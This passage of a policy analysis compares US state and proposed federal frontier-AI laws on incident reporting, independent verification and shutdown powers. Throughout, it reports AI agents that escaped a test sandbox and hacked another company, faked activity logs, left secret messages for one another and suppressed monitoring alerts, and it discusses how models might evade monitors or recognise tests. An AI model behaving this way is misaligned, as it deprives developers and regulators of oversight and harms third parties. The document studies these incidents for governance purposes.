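| People lose control of a frontier model | It causes death or bodily injury |
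| A model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test for this behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

SB 53 does not define loss of control, and developers have to report it only if it kills or injures someone. If a model copied itself to outside servers and ran there for weeks without anyone being able to stop it, but no one was hurt, the developer would not have to report this as a loss of control. The EU Code requires developers to report self-exfiltration even if no one is hurt.

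The injury requirement probably spares the state many minor reports, but officials may learn of a loss of control only after it has caused physical harm, when an earlier warning would have been more useful. To learn about near misses, they have to rely on reports of the fourth kind of incident.

### When a model deceives its developer

The fourth definition is the part of California's reporting rules closest to the concerns of AI control research. A developer could dispute any of its several conditions.

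The model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". Deceiving a customer or another company does not meet this requirement, nor does breaking through a barrier without trying to hide it. The law does not define deception, which can be hard to distinguish from error. For example, if an hour is missing from an agent's activity log, the agent may have deleted the entries or the logging software may have crashed. The model's chain of thought might show which happened, if the model wrote down its real reasons and the developer kept the text.

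The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. An agent that falsely claims to have finished a piece of code has deceived its developer, but it has not necessarily tried to get around a safeguard. It is unclear whether a failed attempt at subversion counts. If it does not, the duty is much less useful, because a developer is most likely to discover an attempt when its monitors catch it.

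A third condition is that the behaviour occurs "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Control researchers often stage situations in which a model could, for instance, switch off a monitor. Without this exclusion, companies might have to report the results, which would give them a reason to run fewer such experiments.

The exclusion in SB 53 covers only evaluations designed to elicit deceptive subversion of the developer's controls. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox during an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but that evaluation measured how good the models were at hacking. If a model deceives its monitors during a hacking test, the exclusion arguably does not apply.

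Finally, the model must act "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The law gives no baseline or method for measuring the increase.

Suppose that an agent inside a company disables a monitor to finish a coding task sooner. The developer could argue that the task put nobody's life at risk. The state could reply that the developer had relied on the monitor to keep the risk of much worse actions low. If the company had assumed that the monitor would catch 95% of dangerous actions, and the incident shows that it catches only 50%, ten times as many will get through as it assumed. The state's interpretation seems better, because this part of the definition is about increased risk and does not require any harm. But its argument depends on knowing how well the monitor worked before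 and after the incident, which SB 53 does not require developers to measure. The developer is also the first to decide whether to report the incident.

### Deadlines and public information

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's reporting form asks for the date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports. Unlike the EU's Code, SB 53 does not require a root cause analysis.

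The public cannot obtain these reports, because the law exempts them from California's public records act. From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) says these annual reports are published, although the statute only requires officials to send them to the legislature and the governor.

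The public will probably learn how many incidents the state reviewed and roughly what they involved, but not which companies reported them. Because so few developers are above the threshold, the office may have to leave out a lot of technical detail to keep the companies anonymous. That would make the reports less useful to researchers who want to know how a monitor failed.

### The first year of SB 53

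The Hugging Face hack was the first prominent test of the reporting rule, and the state concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the emergency office said the incident "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

No deaths or injuries were reported, so the deception definition was the most plausible basis for a report. Snow spoke before the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation in late August. According to Mission Local, the investigation found that agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faked logs are good evidence of deception against a developer's monitoring. The case for treating the incident as reportable therefore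 looks stronger than it did at the hearing, although the state would still have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A later disclosure raises the same question but did not involve a test. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes an October report by OpenAI that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The exclusion for evaluations does not seem to cover agents in ordinary internal use. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

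It is also hard to tell how well developers follow the rest of the law. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Published frameworks are weak evidence that SB 53 has changed much, because the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily, according to the legislature's findings.

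Outsiders can at least compare what a company promised with what it published. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. If the allegation is correct, this is the kind of violation that SB 53 makes easiest to prove, because the commitment is public and anyone can check whether the assessments were published.

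The main enforcement case so far began with the Hugging Face hack. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, which Bonta calls a public nuisance. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from them, whereas SB 53's penalty provision allows only fines.

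The suit also shows how much the state depends on the companies for information. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI responds that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on the dispute yet. If the number is roughly correct, researchers and regulators could have learned from dozens of incidents, and SB 53's definition may have required OpenAI to report few or none of them.

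### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature initially passed a law rather different from California's, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she had already agreed with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

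The original version of New York's RAISE Act covered developers based on the cost of the computation they used. Amendments replaced this test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final law has lower fines than first proposed and does not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California usually allows 15 days.

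New York's other main addition is a specialised regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers must register with the office, which also handles their reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can make rules, whereas California's SB 53 itself authorises regulations only for recognising equivalent federal reporting requirements. New York may therefore be able to clarify terms such as "deceptive techniques" or specify what an incident report must contain without a new law.

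### Illinois and outside audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those in California's law and the amended RAISE Act. An Illinois Senate amendment repeats much of California's list of framework topics almost word for word.

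Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
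|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration or filing | No registration | Registration with a new state office | Disclosure statement filed with the emergency agency |
| Mandatory outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes |

If New York and Illinois define incidents as California does, their 72-hour deadlines would have made little difference to the Hugging Face case. A developer that decides an event does not qualify does not have to report it, whether the deadline is 72 hours or California's 15 days. When an event clearly qualifies, the state learns of it sooner under the shorter deadline, but the developer may not yet know whether its model deceived anyone or its software failed.

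Illinois's audit rule is a bigger change. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. Neither California nor New York requires this (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An auditor could check whether a company had carried out the loss-of-control assessment it committed to in its framework, so a watchdog group would not have to infer this from missing documents. The auditor could also look for unreported incidents, although the evidence would still come largely from the company's own logs and monitors. A compliance audit is less likely to help if the company commits to too little in its framework.

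### The case for disclosure first

Supporters of disclosure requirements argue that legislators do not yet know enough to write detailed safety standards. A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), calls this an evidence dilemma, because a government that acts too early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is meant to produce the missing evidence. It also lets companies, which have much of the expertise, change their methods as the technology changes. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes California's approach as a way to prepare for later regulation without stopping the technology from developing.

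This is a good argument where the science is unsettled, as it is for much of monitoring and control. A statute that required a particular kind of monitor in 2025 might already be out of date. Published frameworks also let researchers compare companies' methods and criticise the weak ones.

Critics respond that companies write their own standards and then largely check their own compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year has largely supported this objection. A watchdog group made the allegation about missing assessments, and OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face hack. Outside investigators could examine the hack only because OpenAI allowed it, and the terms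 excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards from their review.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, though this is hard to establish because the bill never took effect. Its annual audits might not have caught this escape in time, but they would have given the state evidence without relying on a company to volunteer it.

The criticism that companies write their own standards seems less damaging than the problem with incident reports. A government can reasonably let companies choose their methods for a few years if it learns what goes wrong in the meantime. In the summer of 2026, models escaped a test environment and attacked another company, but the state's reporting rule did not apply, as its officials interpreted it. The Carnegie report, which is broadly favourable to SB 53, also concludes that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information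 about serious incidents, and to strengthen outside evaluation.

California could fix part of this without setting technical standards. It could require developers to report loss of control even when nobody is hurt, and to report every case in which a model deceives its monitors in real use, leaving the state to judge how much the risk has increased. Developers would have to file more reports, some about trivial events. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but in August the company called for California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

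## The FRONTIER Act and independent verification in the United States Congress

Congress is considering the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act), which would replace much of the state legislation with national rules. The bill would also require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a new kind of private assessor, licensed by the federal government, that judges whether a developer manages catastrophic risk well enough. The bill is not law, and neither are the draft that preceded it, the later proposals to amend it, or a rival outline called the SAFE AI Act.

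### From the Great American AI Act to H.R. 9925

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a first version as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it ran to 269 pages and also covered the workforce and the sharing of cyber threat information. Its rules for frontier developers largely followed California's, including the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. The draft, titled the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), already provided for IVO audits and whistleblower protection.

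They spent seven weeks revising the frontier provisions, then introduced them as a separate bill on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill, H.R. 9925, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the same day.

The revised bill omits the June draft's whistleblower protections. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes them as the best-thought-out part of that draft. An employee could still report an incident through the bill's confidential channel, as any member of the public could, but the bill would not protect them if the company fired them for it.

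The June draft gave most of the work of running the system to CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The July bill gives it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and does not mention CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* argues that CAISI already lacks staff and resources, and that a new office in the same department would probably do no better. This worry is reasonable because the bill provides fees to cover the cost of registering developers but no money for licensing IVOs or reviewing incident reports.

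Progress since July has been slow. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, pushed for a committee to debate and amend the bill in September. On 16 September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer urged House leaders to act on AI immediately (Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The next day, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and the sponsors must reintroduce it.

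The SAFE AI Act is less developed and is only an outline, so it cannot be compared clause by clause with a finished bill. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, unveiled her own comprehensive framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. On the same day, a House Democrat floated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers.

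### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model using California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. It divides the developers of these models into three tiers, counting each company together with its affiliates. Companies in a higher tier also have all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue in the past 36 months | AI development spending in the same period | Duties added at this tier |
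|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; undergo an annual compliance audit; register with the government; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
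| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain an IVO for ongoing assessment |

A company must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that spends $3 billion on research but sells almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however capable its models were. But the revenue threshold for large developers is far below California's $500 million in a single year, so a young company with heavy spending and modest sales would often face the stricter duties sooner than under California's law.

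The frameworks would cover much the same topics as in California. The main difference is that the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for them within 180 days of enactment and review these every year. SB 53 has no such minimum. How much the federal version would improve on SB 53 depends on the regulations. The Under Secretary could require developers to state how often their monitors miss harmful actions, or could accept a general paragraph on monitoring.

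Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count separately, so a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. Small frontier developers could also be fined, whereas SB 53's penalty applies only to large ones.

The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. This is an odd choice for compute, because training methods keep becoming more efficient. Models as capable as those the law covers today would eventually fall below the threshold, and only Congress could lower it.

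### The annual audit and the ongoing assessment

Every large developer, including the very large ones, would have to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor would check whether the company has substantially complied with its own framework, describe any material departures from it and examine the company's internal controls. For example, if the framework commits the company to monthly tests of its monitors, the auditor would check that the tests took place. The auditor would not judge the quality of the framework itself. Auditors would need relevant technical expertise but no federal licence.

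An independent verification organisation (IVO) would assess whether a very large developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards are adequate, and would have to consider whether monthly tests are enough. The assessment would cover models in internal use as well as released ones. The IVO would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a finding or follow up an incident.

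The IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to soften the findings before the government reads them. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO has seven days to give an opinion on whether these plans are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a response that includes this opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If a state attorney general thinks the redactions go too far, the Under Secretary must review them.

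The bill sets no fine for failing an assessment or ignoring the recommendations. Its penalties apply to companies that do not hire an IVO, refuse it access, fail to submit required documents or misrepresent facts in them. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might fill this gap. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then issue an emergency order restricting the model. A developer that fell short of the standard without posing an imminent risk would face mainly bad publicity.

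### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

IVOs would judge developers against a benchmark called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer would meet it if its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. The bill defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as SB 53.

The simplest way to apply this is to compare expected values. Suppose that benefit *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and value *b*ᵢ, and that with the safeguards in place catastrophe *j* has probability *q*ⱼ and would cost *d*ⱼ. The developer passes if

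Σ *p*ᵢ*b*ᵢ > Σ *q*ⱼ*d*ⱼ.

Read literally, this comparison can permit a great deal of risk. If a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and the only possible catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the developer passes as long as the probability of catastrophe is below 5%. If the benefits double, the limit rises to 10%. The comparison also does not account for whether the developer could easily reduce the risk further, so a company with a very useful model could pass without adopting a cheap safeguard that would halve the remaining risk.

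The word "ensure" supports a stricter reading, under which the benefits must outweigh the risk even on pessimistic assumptions. If an assessor estimated the probability at between 1% and 10%, the model in the first example would pass at 1% but fail at 10%, so it should fail under the stricter reading. The bill does not specify how confident an assessor must be.

The assessor would also have to decide which benefits count. A new model might speed up drug research, but if the previous model already does most of this, the extra benefit could be small. If the assessor instead compares the new model with having no AI at all, almost any model will look worthwhile. The bill does not specify which comparison to use. It also does not specify whether a developer's profits count as benefits, or how to weigh them against lives. The conventional answer to this last question is to put a dollar value on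 lives saved, as American agencies already do when they assess regulations.

The probability of catastrophe is much harder to measure. For a model that might act against its developer's wishes, an assessor would need to know, at minimum, how often the model attempts something dangerous, how often the safeguards miss an attempt, and how often a missed attempt leads to catastrophe. Suppose a company's agents make 100 dangerous attempts a year, its safeguards miss 1% of them, and one missed attempt in 1,000 ends in catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is 100 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.001 a year, or about a 0.1% annual probability.

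Testers could estimate the second number by staging attacks. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses no more than 1% of attempts, they would need about 300 staged attempts without a miss, since 0.99^300 is just under 5%. But the result holds only if the staged attempts resemble real ones, which is doubtful if the model recognises the test or finds a method the testers did not think of. Estimates of the first number have the same weakness, and there is no direct data for the third because no AI system has yet caused such a catastrophe.

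IVOs would probably rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack unaided and whether skilled testers can get past its safeguards. This evidence is useful, but it does not provide the probabilities that the benchmark requires, so IVOs would still have to use judgement to estimate them. Two competent IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

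### Licensing, access and loss of licence

An applicant for a licence would submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan must set out how the applicant will measure the adequacy of a developer's safeguards, how it will prescribe and check corrective action, and how its methods will keep up with the technology. It must also name any subcontractors and describe the staff's qualifications. The IVO remains responsible for work it subcontracts.

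Before issuing a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the benchmark. The second finding is hard to justify on present evidence, and strictly speaking no assessor can ensure that a model meets the benchmark, because the developer decides what to do with the model. Depending on how strictly the Under Secretary interprets this requirement, they might license nobody or accept any plan that looks professional.

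Slow licensing would delay the whole system. The Under Secretary has 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and very large developers must retain an IVO within a year of the first licence being issued to an organisation that can take clients. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days and issued that licence on the last day, developers would have about 18 months from enactment to retain an IVO. The Act sets no deadline for issuing the first licence, so the duty would never take effect if no applicant qualified.

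Once hired, an IVO is entitled to access unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for its work. This wording seems broad enough to include chains of thought and versions of a model without safeguards, which the EU Code mentions but the Act does not. Developers may impose security measures narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report. Developers can restrict annual auditors more tightly, by making them work on company premises and limiting their note-taking.

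The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if, among other grounds, its plan is misleading, it loses its independence or its methods become obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if models it has verified fail to meet the benchmark, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This exception gives IVOs a good reason to put criticism in writing. It may also lead them to recommend every safeguard they can think of, since a long list offers some protection if anything goes wrong.

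### Competing private verifiers

One argument for private verifiers is that durable technical rules are hard to write. In Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements, Andrew Freedman of the policy organisation Fathom argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that verifiers can adapt, unlike fixed rules. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, sees outside evaluation as a fast way to build expertise and learn how companies use their models internally.

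There are good reasons to involve private experts, since a government office may struggle to match the salaries that AI companies pay, and competing assessors can try different tests for behaviour that nobody yet knows how to measure well. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support may help the bill pass, but it is weak evidence that the assessments would be demanding.

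Developers would choose and pay their own IVOs, which would create a conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. The IVO market could be worse in one respect, because few companies would fall into the top tier. Losing one client might cost an IVO a third of its income, and both the IVO and the developer would know this when the IVO wrote its report.

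The bill addresses some of this. The Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest and make IVOs disclose their funding sources, and the official who leads each assessment must certify that the IVO has no conflicts. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on the number of licensed IVOs and their independence from the industry.

Some protections are stronger for annual auditors than for IVOs. The Act bars developers and annual auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and bars developers from making an auditor's pay depend on its findings. For IVOs, whose judgements matter more, it leaves such rules to the Under Secretary. It does not stop a developer from replacing an IVO after a critical report.

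IVOs would also be largely immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity may be necessary to attract assessors, since a single disaster could bankrupt one. But accountability for real-world outcomes, which Freedman regards as essential, would then depend almost entirely on the threat of losing a licence.

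That threat would probably deter an IVO from hiding a serious flaw. It is less effective against an honest IVO that prefers relatively easy tests, because the tests' weakness may not show until something goes wrong. A simple remedy would be for the Under Secretary to assign each developer an IVO from the licensed pool and pay it with fees collected from developers. Private experts would still do the work and could compete on quality, but developers could no longer choose a lenient IVO.

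### Which incidents developers must report

The FRONTIER Act defines critical safety incidents more broadly than California's SB 53. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights, whereas SB 53 covers these events only when they involve death or injury. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred.

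The bill does not define loss of control, so the term could cover any case where a model escapes its sandbox, or only cases where the developer can no longer shut the model down. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 would be reportable under the broader reading and arguable under the narrower one. The EU Code's definition, which includes losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model, would settle most such cases, because a developer is not reliably directing a model that attacks another company without instructions.

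The bill also covers deception against a developer's controls or monitoring, in almost the same words as California's law. It keeps the exclusion for tests designed to elicit this behaviour and the requirement that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". These conditions would matter less than in California, because many of the worst cases would also count as loss of control, which has no exclusion for tests. They would still matter when a model deceives its monitors but remains in its sandbox.

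Two additions would widen the duty further. One would cover near misses, such as when a firewall blocks an agent's attempt to copy its own weights to an outside server. Near misses are valuable to monitoring researchers because they include the occasions when safeguards worked. Without them, if the government hears about five attempts that monitors missed, it cannot tell whether there were ten attempts in total or ten thousand. But the Under Secretary would receive many more reports, some of them about ordinary software faults, and would need staff to sort through them.

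The other addition would cover incidents that a developer should have known about. As the bill stands, the 72 hours begin only when the developer learns of the relevant facts, so a company with poor monitoring can stay silent without breaking the law. A should-have-known rule would remove this advantage of poor monitoring. Regulators and courts would then have to decide what competent monitoring involves, such as whether a company must review its agents' logs every day, and there is no settled standard yet. But a near-miss rule without a should-have-known rule would place most of the burden on the companies that monitor best.

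Subramanyam wants to add rules to the FRONTIER Act on containment, meaning measures to keep a model inside the environment where its developer runs it. He sought the change in August after the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such rules could, for example, require developers to cut a model off from the internet during dangerous tests, or to have someone attack the sandbox before they put a capable model inside it. The Under Secretary could probably require some of this without an amendment, through the minimum requirements for frameworks, but a later official could drop those requirements more easily than a duty written into the Act.

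### Preemption of state laws

Federal law can displace, or preempt, state law on the same subject. President Trump first tried to restrain state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court and calling for recommendations for federal legislation to preempt them. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect as planned the following month.

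The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", although Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the idea a "generational mistake", arguing that states had protected the public from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft traded away state protections for children, civil rights and consumers.

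The July bill addresses much of the second objection. It preempts only state rules that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still pass laws to protect children, regulate the companies and people who use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. They could also enforce laws that do not single out AI developers, so California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI could probably continue. Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI* reports that the consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause but endorsed the revised bill.

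The sponsors are almost certainly targeting SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names. The July version goes further than the draft in one respect, because it has no expiry date.

Supporters want to spare companies a patchwork of state rules. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors argue that one national standard would protect the public and give developers clear rules. So far the differences between states are fairly small. The three state laws have similar definitions and differ mainly in deadlines, registration and audits, which companies of this size can manage. The argument will be stronger if more states legislate and impose conflicting requirements, such as different tests before release.

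Opponents can point to the first year of SB 53. California passed a law while Congress had none, and when an incident exposed a weakness in the law's reporting rule, the state could at least consider amending it. If a federal definition had a similar flaw, states could not fix it, and Congress might take years to do so. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue under the federal law, but they could not change what it requires. The incident clause also refers to any AI model, not only frontier models, so states might be unable to require incident reports about models below the federal compute threshold, even though the federal law would not require those reports itself.

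In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects to preemption and to the lack of whistleblower provisions. California's whistleblower rules might survive preemption because they protect employees rather than require developers to disclose information, but the bill leaves this unclear.

The federal rules would be stronger than the state ones in several ways, including minimum requirements for frameworks and a broader definition of incidents. This makes preemption easier to defend than it was in June, though its timing is harder to justify. As written, the bill does not delay preemption, but it gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports and large developers a year to publish their frameworks. For up to six months, developers might have no working duty to report a loss of control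 to any American government. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praises the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Congress could avoid the gap by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty begins.

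## Powers to suspend or shut down a model

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned of a method Amazon researchers found for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards and using the model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The restriction covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

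Export law is poorly suited to suspending or shutting down a model because it governs who may receive a technology, not whether anyone may run it. Members of Congress have proposed several more direct powers, none of which is law. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced on the same day in July, would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill to block the release of unsafe models. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would ban developers from releasing advanced models unless they take part in government tests.

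| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft (as reported) | Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Probably the Commerce Department | Secretary of Energy runs the tests |
| Required finding | Imminent catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" has occurred | The model is unsafe | None; failure to take part is enough |
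| Duration | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit | Unknown | Until the developer complies |
| Hearing | On request, with a decision within 30 days | Petition within 48 hours, with a decision within five days | Unknown | None specified |
| Court review | After a final order | Petition within 60 days of the order | Yes, in federal court | None specified |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million per violation per day; prison for wilful violations | $20 million per day | Unknown | No maximum; at least $1 million per day |

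### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order suspending a model after preliminarily determining that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger were too imminent to allow it. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To suspend the model for longer, the Secretary would have to set out the facts and reasons in a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. Each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts.

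A developer has 10 days to request a hearing on a provisional order. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, so the developer does not have to prove that its model is safe. The bill does not define the phrase, but federal contracting rules use it for information that supports a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low standard.

The timetable is tight for the government too. If the developer applies on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain before the provisional order lapses. Once it lapses, the Secretary cannot issue a final order, or another provisional order on the same facts.

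Orders can cover development and internal use as well as release, and they can be partial. For example, the Secretary could ban running a model with internet access but allow other uses. By default, an order also applies to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by slightly altering and renaming the model.

A developer that ignored a provisional order for all 45 days could owe $450 million for a single continuing violation. The largest companies could afford this, so executives may worry more about the criminal penalty of up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations.

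### The kill switch bill

The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, also requires companies to prepare for a shutdown, which section 8 does not. They would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference (running a trained model to produce output), cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system. This requirement would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power.

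Homeland Security could order a company to act only after determining that a covered incident had occurred. There are four kinds:

- an AI system or anyone else interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
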